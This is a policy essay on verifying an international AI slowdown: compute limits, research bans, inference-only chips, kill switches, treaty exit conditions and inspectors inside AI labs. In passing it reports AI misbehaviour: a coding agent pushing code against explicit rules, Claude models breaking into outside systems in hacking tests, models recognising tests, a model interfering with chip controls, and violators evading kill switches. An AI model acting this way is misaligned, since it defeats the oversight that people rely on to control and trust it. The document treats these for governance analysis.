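MIRI's two limits, 10^22 FLOP for monitoring and 10^24 for prohibition, are a hundredfold apart. At the rate Ho and colleagues found, algorithmic progress would make up this difference in ln 100 / ln 2.83 = 4.4 years (2.8 to 7.8 years across the 95% interval). Anyone could then train, without approval, a model as capable as the best one the agreement had originally allowed under monitoring.

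Later estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress differ. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4-fold a year and another estimate of about 3-fold, based on the falling prices of open models.

The rate may have risen since then. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz describes a METR investigation inside Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted some of the key findings. Ho's yearly factor of 2.83 would become about 8 at twice the speed, because progress compounds and the factor would be squared.

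| Estimate | Yearly gain | 10^24 ceiling after two years | Hundredfold gap closes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, at 10^19 FLOP | 1.88 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 7.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 6.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.83 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 4.4 years |
| Amodei's 2025 guess | 4 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues' rate, doubled | 8 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 2.2 years |

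The last row is a rough guess at the current rate. Progress under a halt may be slower, because METR measured capability, which also grows with compute, and because a halt would end much of the research behind the speed-up. Still, governments negotiating today would be unwise to count on much more than three years.

The draft's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters would become a problem sooner. Sixteen H100s can do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. After 19 months of algorithmic progress at Ho's rate, or nine months at the doubled rate, such a cluster could train in a year a model that had needed the full 10^24 FLOP.

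### How much compute research needs

Researchers often seem able to find better methods without large clusters, so a limit on compute might not slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken it. Barnett studied 36 pretraining innovations behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Using the original papers to estimate how much compute each innovation needed, Barnett found that about half needed no more than eight H100s. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could now perform in under two hours.

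A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some still needed a lot of hardware to test. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

These figures cover only the published experiments behind ideas that worked. They leave out failed attempts, most later tests at larger scale, the secret methods of closed companies and all post-training. The later tests may be the most important omission. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites practitioners who say that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea that would be very valuable in a large run may look modest, or even harmful, in a small one. Researchers with 16 chips might therefore discard an idea as important as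 the transformer.

They might also notice it, because even in Gundlach's small experiments the transformer had about an eightfold advantage over the LSTM.

The compute used to develop new methods has been rising by about 2.5 times a year. If this growth continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, and innovations that need substantial training will typically use 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks limits at that level could slow progress. But researchers may be using more chips because they have more, and would probably use fewer if chips were scarce.

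A compute limit would therefore mainly slow the discovery of methods that suit very large runs. It would do little to stop research on methods that suit small runs, and those are the methods a violator with a small hidden cluster would want.

### How inspectors could verify a research ban

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking a research ban but does not settle which research the ban should cover. A government could use them against three kinds of violators: a secret state project, a known AI company, or a few academics with modest resources.

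| Target | Number | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Projects with very few people |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, monitoring software, review of plans and papers, signed statements from staff | Work done somewhere else |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checking training methods and data, monitoring what models write, allowing only approved models | Undeclared chips |
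| Spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development or spread of AI that can do research, keeping methods secret | Whatever has already spread |

Five of the 28 aren't verification in the usual sense. For instance, leaders could tell officials to report violations even when a superior had ordered the violations, which would discourage secret projects without detecting any.

The ban could be useful without stopping all research. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people matter for frontier research, and speculates that making the work a crime would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, closing the hundredfold gap with 10% of the effort would take 44 years instead of 4.4. If progress instead followed the square root of effort, it would take 14 years. However, the remaining effort might be unusually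 productive, since it would include work by any government determined enough to break the agreement.

#### Whistleblowers and inspections

Whistleblower rewards have a precedent in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects to people who report financial misconduct, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A scientist on a secret state project would take a much greater risk, so Scher suggests offering asylum that extends to the scientist's family. Rewards intrude little on privacy, because they rely on people who already know about the violation.

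A tip would usually have to lead to a search. Researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so a search could find notes, code and experiment logs. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No state has used this right. Governments have agreed to such inspections, but they may not be willing to demand one. Searches are intrusive, and a foreign government could use them to steal secrets or harass opponents. Scher suggests requiring approval from an international judge whom the host country has accepted.

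Screening every researcher with a polygraph would be worse. The CIA and the NSA polygraph their staff, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable. Suppose inspectors test 30,000 researchers, of whom 30 are breaking the ban, and the test catches 80% of violators but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 24 violators and about 1,500 innocent people. A failed test could reasonably justify further investigation, but it would not prove a violation.

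#### Reading code and approving research

At declared companies, an AI system could read all the code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only whether it had found prohibited work. Programmers already use automated tools to check code for bugs and security flaws. This would protect trade secrets better than human review, though resident inspectors could add their own judgement. Inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted everything, and that the AI system was competent, hard to trick and not helping to hide violations.

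Employees would lose much more privacy under some of the other options. A company might have to install monitoring software on their devices or make them work in secure rooms without phones. Employers already do this for classified work, but outside inspectors do not normally oversee it.

Advance approval would hinder science the most. It would require high-risk organisations to register their research plans before starting and submit their results before publishing. Ethics boards already review research on people, and the US Food and Drug Administration reviews drug trials. The precedents for secrecy are older. The US Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapon designs by default, and a 1951 law lets the government block publication of sensitive patent applications.

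Computer scientists often work in the open, sometimes in public code repositories, and would have to stop doing so in high-risk fields. Because nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to, a cautious reviewer would block a lot of harmless work. Registration would at least prevent accidental violations, and anyone who avoided it would find it hard to claim an honest mistake.

#### Checking training runs for new methods

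Inspectors could also catch secret research when someone tries to use it. A violator might develop a method on a few hidden chips and then want a large cluster to train a model with it. Inspectors would monitor most large clusters and could reject any run whose code contained an unfamiliar and relevant technique. Automated review could limit how much of the code people saw.

Gundlach's findings make this check look more valuable, because a method that works well only at large scale is of little use to someone without access to a large cluster. The check would not address methods that work well on small clusters, or a large data centre that inspectors hadn't found.

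Inspectors could also test models for unexplained improvements. If compute is fixed and research has stopped, capability should stay roughly level, so a jump would suggest a violation. But estimates of normal progress range from 1.88-fold to 4-fold a year, and researchers can't yet predict accurately what capability a given amount of compute should produce. An unexplained doubling of efficiency would therefore justify questions but would not prove a violation. The evidence would be weaker still if models could recognise when they were being tested.

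### When AI systems do the research

AI companies already delegate some of this work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, and people were still central to the process.

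Automating AI research makes secret projects easier to staff. Today a violator needs both computing power and rare experts, who may have doubts, talk to friends or accept a reward for reporting the project. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a violator will need only computing power, with no staff to recruit who might defect. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem because they could run both the experiments and the AI researchers designing them. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, too small for satellites to find reliably, could hold about 50 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, and each copy could work on many tasks at once. K3 may not be capable enough to do this research, but later models of that size could be.

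Automating AI research makes inspection easier on declared chips. Few people would object to an inspector recording everything an AI system writes while it does research, whereas recording everything a scientist writes would be a serious intrusion. AI companies already scan their models' conversations for some forbidden uses, and adding AI research to those uses would be a small step. Proving to a rival government that the scan covers every chip would be far harder. People would also try to disguise their requests, as they do to get round other filters. Some privacy problem would remain, because scanning a model's conversations also means reading what customers write.

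Written instructions to the AI systems would not be enough. Tech Trenches describes a coding agent that twice pushed code to a shared repository, although its written rules forbade this in capital letters.

Governments could instead make chips run only approved models. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record. Governments could also try to prevent anyone from developing models that are good at AI research. As a possible rule, Scher suggests limiting code to 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Such a rule would probably also make models worse at ordinary programming, and evaluators cannot establish the upper limit of what a model can do.

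A research ban would be much easier to verify if it came before AI models that can do capable AI research were widely available. If the weights of such a model were already public, a violator might not need to recruit experts, so inspectors would have to find the chips instead.

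## Hardware designs that make a halt, or its end, reversible

Inspectors would have less to check if chips could not do prohibited work, or if a rival government could switch them off. Two detailed plans from 2026 rely on hardware of this kind. The "hardwired pause" would replace the world's AI chips with ones that can run models but not train them. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would let computing power grow but give rivals the means to destroy whatever was added. Some of the parts exist, but nobody has built or tested either system as a whole.

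### Chips that run models but cannot train them

In early October, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a hardwired pause, according to a Nautilus interview with two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Under the proposal, governments would stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models but let them make inference-only chips. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived. The pause would last about ten years, and people could keep using existing models throughout.

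Holliday explained that training requires certain operations that the new chips would restrict. To train a model, a program repeats this update many times:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the model's error and η sets the size of each correction. To find the corrections, the chips work backwards through the model from its error, which requires storing many intermediate results. They then combine their corrections with those of other chips and overwrite the weights. Inference only runs the model forwards, so a designer could remove or severely limit these functions and still have a useful chip. But training and inference consist mostly of the same multiplications, and a developer can estimate the corrections by changing the weights slightly and seeing how the answers change. This takes far more computing, but removing the backward pass is still not enough to prevent training if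 the chip's owner can load any weights.

A stricter design fixes one approved model's weights in the circuits, so that nobody can change them. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen wrote in Mint that such chips already exist, but sell poorly because new models soon replace the ones built into them. A pause would remove that drawback. The design would also make it possible to count copies of a model, as long as the weights existed only in chips. But if a built-in model turned out to be dangerous, its developer could not retrain it, and owners would have to switch the chips off or scrap them. The design therefore suits models that are already known to be fairly safe.

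Most of the enforcement would happen at the factories. Each of ASML's most advanced lithography machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to move, and the mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. *Building the Pause Button*, by the pro-halt campaign group PauseAI, says the machines already have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and that governments could halt all production if tracking failed.

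The ten-year figure depends on how quickly training methods improve, as the three professors acknowledge. If D is the compute that a dangerous model needs today, H is the most that a hidden cluster could do in a year, and g is the yearly gain in efficiency, the pause stays safe for roughly:

T = ln(D/H) / ln g

Suppose D is 10^27 FLOP (an invented figure) and inspectors can find any cluster larger than 10,000 H100-equivalents, so H is about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. T is then two years at the 2.83-fold yearly gain that Ho's team estimated, and a little over three years at 1.88-fold, the slowest rate in the earlier comparison. For the pause to last ten years, the yearly gain g would have to fall to about 1.23. Taking away the chips that researchers use for experiments might slow progress that much, but nobody knows, and the plan would be much safer if it also limited research.

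### Replacing the old chips

Until the new chips arrive, the old ones have to run models for customers without being used to train any. The world has roughly 42 million H100-equivalents. Once engineers had designed the new chips and adapted the production lines, factories would need about a year and a half to replace the old chips one for one at this year's estimated rate of sales.

Fithian says the tools for checking the old chips are still in development. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out what they would have to achieve. Its author would be confident that checks on inference substantially slowed training, given today's algorithms, only if at least one of these were in place:

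- Tests that account for more than 95% of a data centre's computation.
- Memory wipes every few minutes, so that a hidden training run keeps losing its progress.
- Recomputation of answers that leaves less than 0.01% of their capacity for hidden data.

The author knew of no prototype that reached any of these. Rinberg's team got the hidden share below 0.5%, but that limit is still 50 times too high.

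Fithian argues that the size of the violation makes up for some of this. He thinks GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and that such a run would be hard to disguise as serving customers. But Astra may be the wrong comparison, because most of the Claude models released this year used less than 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could do in a month. An inspector who counted on runs being as conspicuous as Astra's could miss one that was a fifth as large and nearly as worrying.

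The three professors also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work. These would reduce the pause's harm to science, but anyone who seized a preserve would have a head start in any new race.

Ending a hardwired pause would take time. Factories could go back to making training chips, but developers would have to wait until enough had been made and installed. The delay would make a mistaken halt more harmful, but it would also give other countries time to notice that a country was leaving the pause.

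### Plan A's declared sites and kill switches

The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips and move them into licensed data centres that each side can audit. They pause training, then resume it under a capability ceiling that rises for both at the same time. Companies must publish their research methods.

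Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the project's estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Its author, Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, gave similar figures in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. About 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

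The cost looks small compared with what companies spend on chips. The coverage looks optimistic, because Koopmanschap and Barten expected investigators to leave around a million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, unaccounted for. Even 1.5% of today's stock is about 630,000, several times the number of chips Fithian thinks trained Astra. Plan A does not depend on preventing a secret project of that size. It calculates that hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly and repeatedly improving itself), and it aims to keep the legal projects well ahead in the meantime. Under a hardwired pause, the legal projects would stop advancing, so a secret project of the same size would be much more dangerous.

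If legal computing grew and the deal then failed after several years, everyone would race again with far more chips than before. Kokotajlo therefore wants the chips that countries add after the deal to be easy to destroy. The plan uses two methods to achieve this.

One design gives each country a kill switch over its rival's chips. American chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, Chinese chips would need them from the United States, and the chips would stop working if the messages stopped. The other design puts each country's new data centres where its rival could destroy them without bloodshed and with less risk of a world war. China would build in Canada, and the United States would build in Mongolia. Each country would keep roughly the chips it had before the deal in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach.

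Destruction would return computing power to about its earlier level, but it would not undo what people had learned. Published methods would remain public, and China would keep whatever it had learned about making chips. The models would also survive if anyone had got the weights out. Alexander describes data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and whose guards search people for drives.

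The authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan soon. In an interview, Kokotajlo gave a 5–20% chance that something like it happens, and about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even then. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports individual authors' estimates of 3–15%. He also reports the project's estimate of a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, which is about 6% a year if the risk is constant. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy by assuming the political change the policy needs. This is fair, though a design can still be useful to a government that has already changed its mind.

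### A sudden jump when the deal fails

With nearly even odds of failure, it matters a great deal whether the destruction would work. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares the plan to people who stop a fire at the city gates and then fill the city with dry wood. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so if compute has grown by a factor K, the speed-up is:

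5^(log₁₀ K)

For K = 100 this is 25, and for K = 10,000 it is about 600. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A country that broke the deal could also start using every published method that regulators had banned.

Davidson doubts that anyone could respond in time. Inspectors might need days to confirm a violation, while the violator used millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. The violator could secretly disable the kill switches, fly in troops to defend the data centres, or move the model weights elsewhere before the data centres were bombed. Deciding where to put data centres also gets harder with more than two AI powers. If Europe put some within American reach and others within Chinese reach, neither the US nor China could stop Europe on its own.

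Davidson worries most that governments would choose not to act. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own in return, so the fear of retaliation that discourages nuclear attacks would also discourage enforcement of the deal. The losses would go well beyond data centres, because to stop a violator from quickly rebuilding, the other side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb a violator's data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would then be catastrophic.

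Davidson would rather start by freezing the amount of hardware and raising capability slowly through better methods. Governments could later add chips if that seemed safer, but they would find it very hard to scrap trillions of dollars' worth of existing chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favours a similar variant with heavy limits on the supply of chips, and thinks it might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The drawback of both versions is that methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson also thinks that capability gained from more computing is probably safer, since developers can use large models whose written reasoning people can follow.

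The strength of the objection depends on what would have happened without a deal. It should worry people who think a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion, because Plan A would supply the chips. It matters much less to people who think an explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, since they would see little added harm if it came faster. The hardwired pause largely avoids this problem because its new chips couldn't be used for training, although methods could still improve during the pause.

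### Kill switches that misfire

Suppose a kill switch lets a chip run for a week after each "continue" message. The rival would then need up to a week to stop the chip, which is half the length of the explosion that Davidson fears in 2033. If each message lasts an hour, the switch is fast enough, but even if nobody breaks the deal, any network failure longer than an hour stops every chip that depends on the messages, including those that hospitals and banks use.

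False alarms are also likely across many sites. If monitors watch 1,000 data centres and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. The parties would need a way to investigate an alarm before anyone destroyed anything. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for explaining in detail how each side could see and destroy the other's computing without including any decision procedures.

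*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that shutting down a whole chip is too drastic, because not every threat calls for it and other programs on the same system would stop too. It proposes hardware that normally runs AI at full speed and slows it down by degrees when needed. With such chips, a country could slow one suspicious data centre while inspectors looked into it, and a mistake would do little harm. The paper also considers a threat that most designs neglect: the model running on the chip might try to interfere with the control. The mechanism therefore has to operate at a lower level of the system than anything the model can reach.

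Deliberate abuse is harder to prevent through design. China could threaten to withhold its messages during a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs. The main protection is that the United States could do the same, but the threat of retaliation might also deter both countries from punishing a real violation.

### Conditions for lifting a limit

Both plans eventually allow training again, so governments need to agree on when it can resume. Finke looked for precedents in agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None named specific criteria that would end the whole treaty. Their provisions for ending participation mostly covered a member that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

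Finke separates conditions that end an agreement from conditions that relax it, for instance by raising a ceiling on training compute. He grades the options on how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties could verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
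|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be agreed later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

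Progress on safety is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, which Finke considers the most important of the four criteria. But progress on safety is difficult to define. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had used the private test as its exit condition would have lifted the limit too early. Incident counts could instead keep the limit in place too long, because someone who wanted to keep it could cause incidents on purpose.

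A fixed end date is simple, but nobody knows which date to choose. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that the United States and China both keep. If AI's dangerous period of growth would last 18 months at full speed, the model gives a 6.7% chance of global catastrophe with a 24-month pause and 2.3% with a 36-month pause. If that period would last 36 months, the chances are 26.1% and 10.3%. The model makes many assumptions, but its results show how much the right pause length depends on the length of the dangerous period, which governments could not know when they signed.

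Finke recommends an agreement that combines several of the conditions. It would run for five years while a new organisation worked out criteria covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the criteria by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The ozone treaties worked in a similar way, since countries first committed to research and settled the binding limits later. Finke would impose the AI limits from the start, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

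Raising the ceiling gradually, as Finke proposes, also reduces the sudden jump. If governments doubled a limit of 10^24 FLOP every six months, developers would need seven doublings, or three and a half years, to pass 10^26. Governments could stop raising the limit at any step if something went wrong, but a gradual ceiling only helps while everyone obeys it.

#### Four months' notice

States could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has bought enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre. Because the fastest such project so far took about four months, a member that gave notice as construction began would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. The Washington Naval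 Treaty of 1922, for example, required two years. But the NPT requires only three months, as did New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia.

The other members would want a longer warning. Four months might be enough under a hardwired pause, since a country that left would still have to make training chips. Under Plan A the chips would already be in place, and a country planning a two-week sprint would have no reason to announce it. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if every country able to build frontier AI had joined, partly because such clauses have caused trouble. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many states still do not accept North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as valid.

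### Who benefits from a long pause

A long halt also gives some people a reason to prolong it. The hardwired pause proposal concedes that developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. With no new models to compete against, a company whose weights were built into millions of chips could keep its customers for years. Finke raises a similar concern about a single global AI project, which might become powerful relative to any one member state. If the treaty could end only once a particular country had joined the project, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

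Supporters of chip controls reply that the burden on everyone else would be light. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. At that rate, a 5% increase would disappear in about seven weeks. This is a good answer to concerns about cost, but it does not address who would approve models or when the limits should end.

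Plan A deals with part of this by requiring companies to publish their methods and by letting several companies in several countries catch up, so that no single developer controls the best AI. Davidson objects that this would also help China catch up, and fears that a Chinese victory after a breakdown could produce a global dictatorship. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%. If both sides carried out the destruction, the American advantage would return to ten to one, but Davidson thinks they might not.

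An expiry date limits how long anyone can hold such power, because supporters have to win agreement for each extension. But it also lets a single government that wants to race wait for the date. Finke notes that companies expecting a limit to lapse could spend its last years preparing to train, which would make the jump at the end larger.

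## Inspectors inside AI companies, and how much certainty is enough

Special chips and kill switches would take years to install, and no instrument can detect whether an experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable. Someone inside the company can often find out by reading the experiment's plan. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) therefore proposes that the United States and China place inspectors in each other's AI companies.

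### Whole-lab inspection

The two researchers work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and published the idea in August, a week after the letter from AI company employees. They call it whole-lab inspection. Inspectors would be able to see nearly everything. They would enter offices and data centres, examine the hardware, question staff, and have read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

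According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and save logs of the jobs that run on their chips. Inspectors could use AI systems to search these records, much as Scher proposed for research bans.

This access would help most with limits on pace. A power meter can show that 5,000 chips were busy all week. An inspector who can read the code and the messages about the job can learn what it was for and whether a person or an AI agent started it. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most compute and check whether they are capabilities research. They could also enforce a limit on how long agents work unsupervised, or a rule that only people may start training runs and approve releases. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days and the AI Futures Project's 5% share for capabilities work would need this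 kind of evidence.

Inspectors could also check post-training by looking at which skills the training tasks were meant to improve and comparing the model's abilities before and after. A model that recognises tests could distort the comparison, but not the list of training tasks. Choussat and Khoja would let companies continue safety training and some narrow scientific work, including on mathematically verified code. The exception for verified code looks risky, because a model that gets better at writing it may also get better at AI research.

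### Are the existing records good enough?

Choussat and Khoja claim that none of this requires new inventions. Governments could start with ordinary log-in accounts and door passes. Whether the inspections would work depends on how complete the records are and whether anyone can review them all.

Two recent cases at Anthropic are discouraging. A Russian news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), describes a setting, meant only for Anthropic's staff, that turned off the bioweapons filters and logging on platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. They were off for eleven months, affecting 133 million conversations with about 50,000 contractors. The raw transcripts survived, and Anthropic found no clearly malicious use in them, but its monitoring systems received none of this traffic until April 2026.

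Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. In August, staff collecting files for METR came across transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

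The second case also supports inspection, since the prospect of outsiders coming to look led the company to find the missing files. But it also shows how much inspectors would have to read. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had picked out of 481 million. A person reading one a minute would need about 85 years of full-time work to get through those 9.2 million. Inspectors would therefore depend on AI readers, and a Chinese inspector who used Claude to search Anthropic's files would be trusting the inspected company's own product. Anthropic would be just as reluctant to let a Chinese model read all its files. Nobody has yet built an AI reader that both governments would trust.

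A company made both mistakes and then disclosed them. A government that wanted to cheat could keep prohibited work off the recorded systems or do it somewhere else. Choussat and Khoja rely on chip tracking to expose hidden projects, although Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for existing chips the step most likely to fail. The evidence supports the claim that inspections could begin soon with existing tools, but not that they would work against a state determined to cheat.

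### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI promised something similar but weaker in September 2026. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. He called this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. OpenAI endorsed the idea within days.

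The companies and the evaluators then argued over what the evaluators could publish. As late as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over this, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would carry information to competitors. One possible precaution was to have employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic told reporters that this account did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

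Anthropic announced its terms on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share details when there is a strong enough reason.

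| | Whole-lab inspection | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | In place since October 2026 |
| Who sends the inspectors | A rival government | A nonprofit that the company accepted |
| What they check | Limits in an international agreement | The company's own practices and promises |
| What they can't see | No stated exceptions | Customer data, legal material, model architecture |
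| Who gets the findings | The inspectors' government | The public, after redactions |
| What secures their access | The agreement, and the threat of retaliation | The company's consent |

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such business ties in an open letter. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets free use of their models.

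OpenAI had not presented its own plan by October 19, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In December, Mowshowitz praised both companies for letting evaluators in but judged that neither was giving them the full access it had promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. The comparison with banks is also generous. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that evaluators get in at the company's discretion and are far less independent than bank examiners are required to be.

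### What METR could and could not confirm

On October 20, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August. The review shows how much outsiders can learn from a company's own account. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low because the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from any misalignment the company had missed.

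In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had much less faith in the rest of the argument. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

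The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, before METR had employee-level access. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but could not compare that evidence with the underlying records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

A separate METR team saw much more. Between August 12 and October 29, four researchers studied Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. They agreed in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. They also concluded that the public report had understated how much progress was speeding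 up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A government relying on the published report could therefore have believed it had more time than it did.

Other people can't check this work, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the findings harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A Chinese official who wanted to know how quickly Anthropic was advancing would have to trust an American nonprofit that the company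 had invited in.

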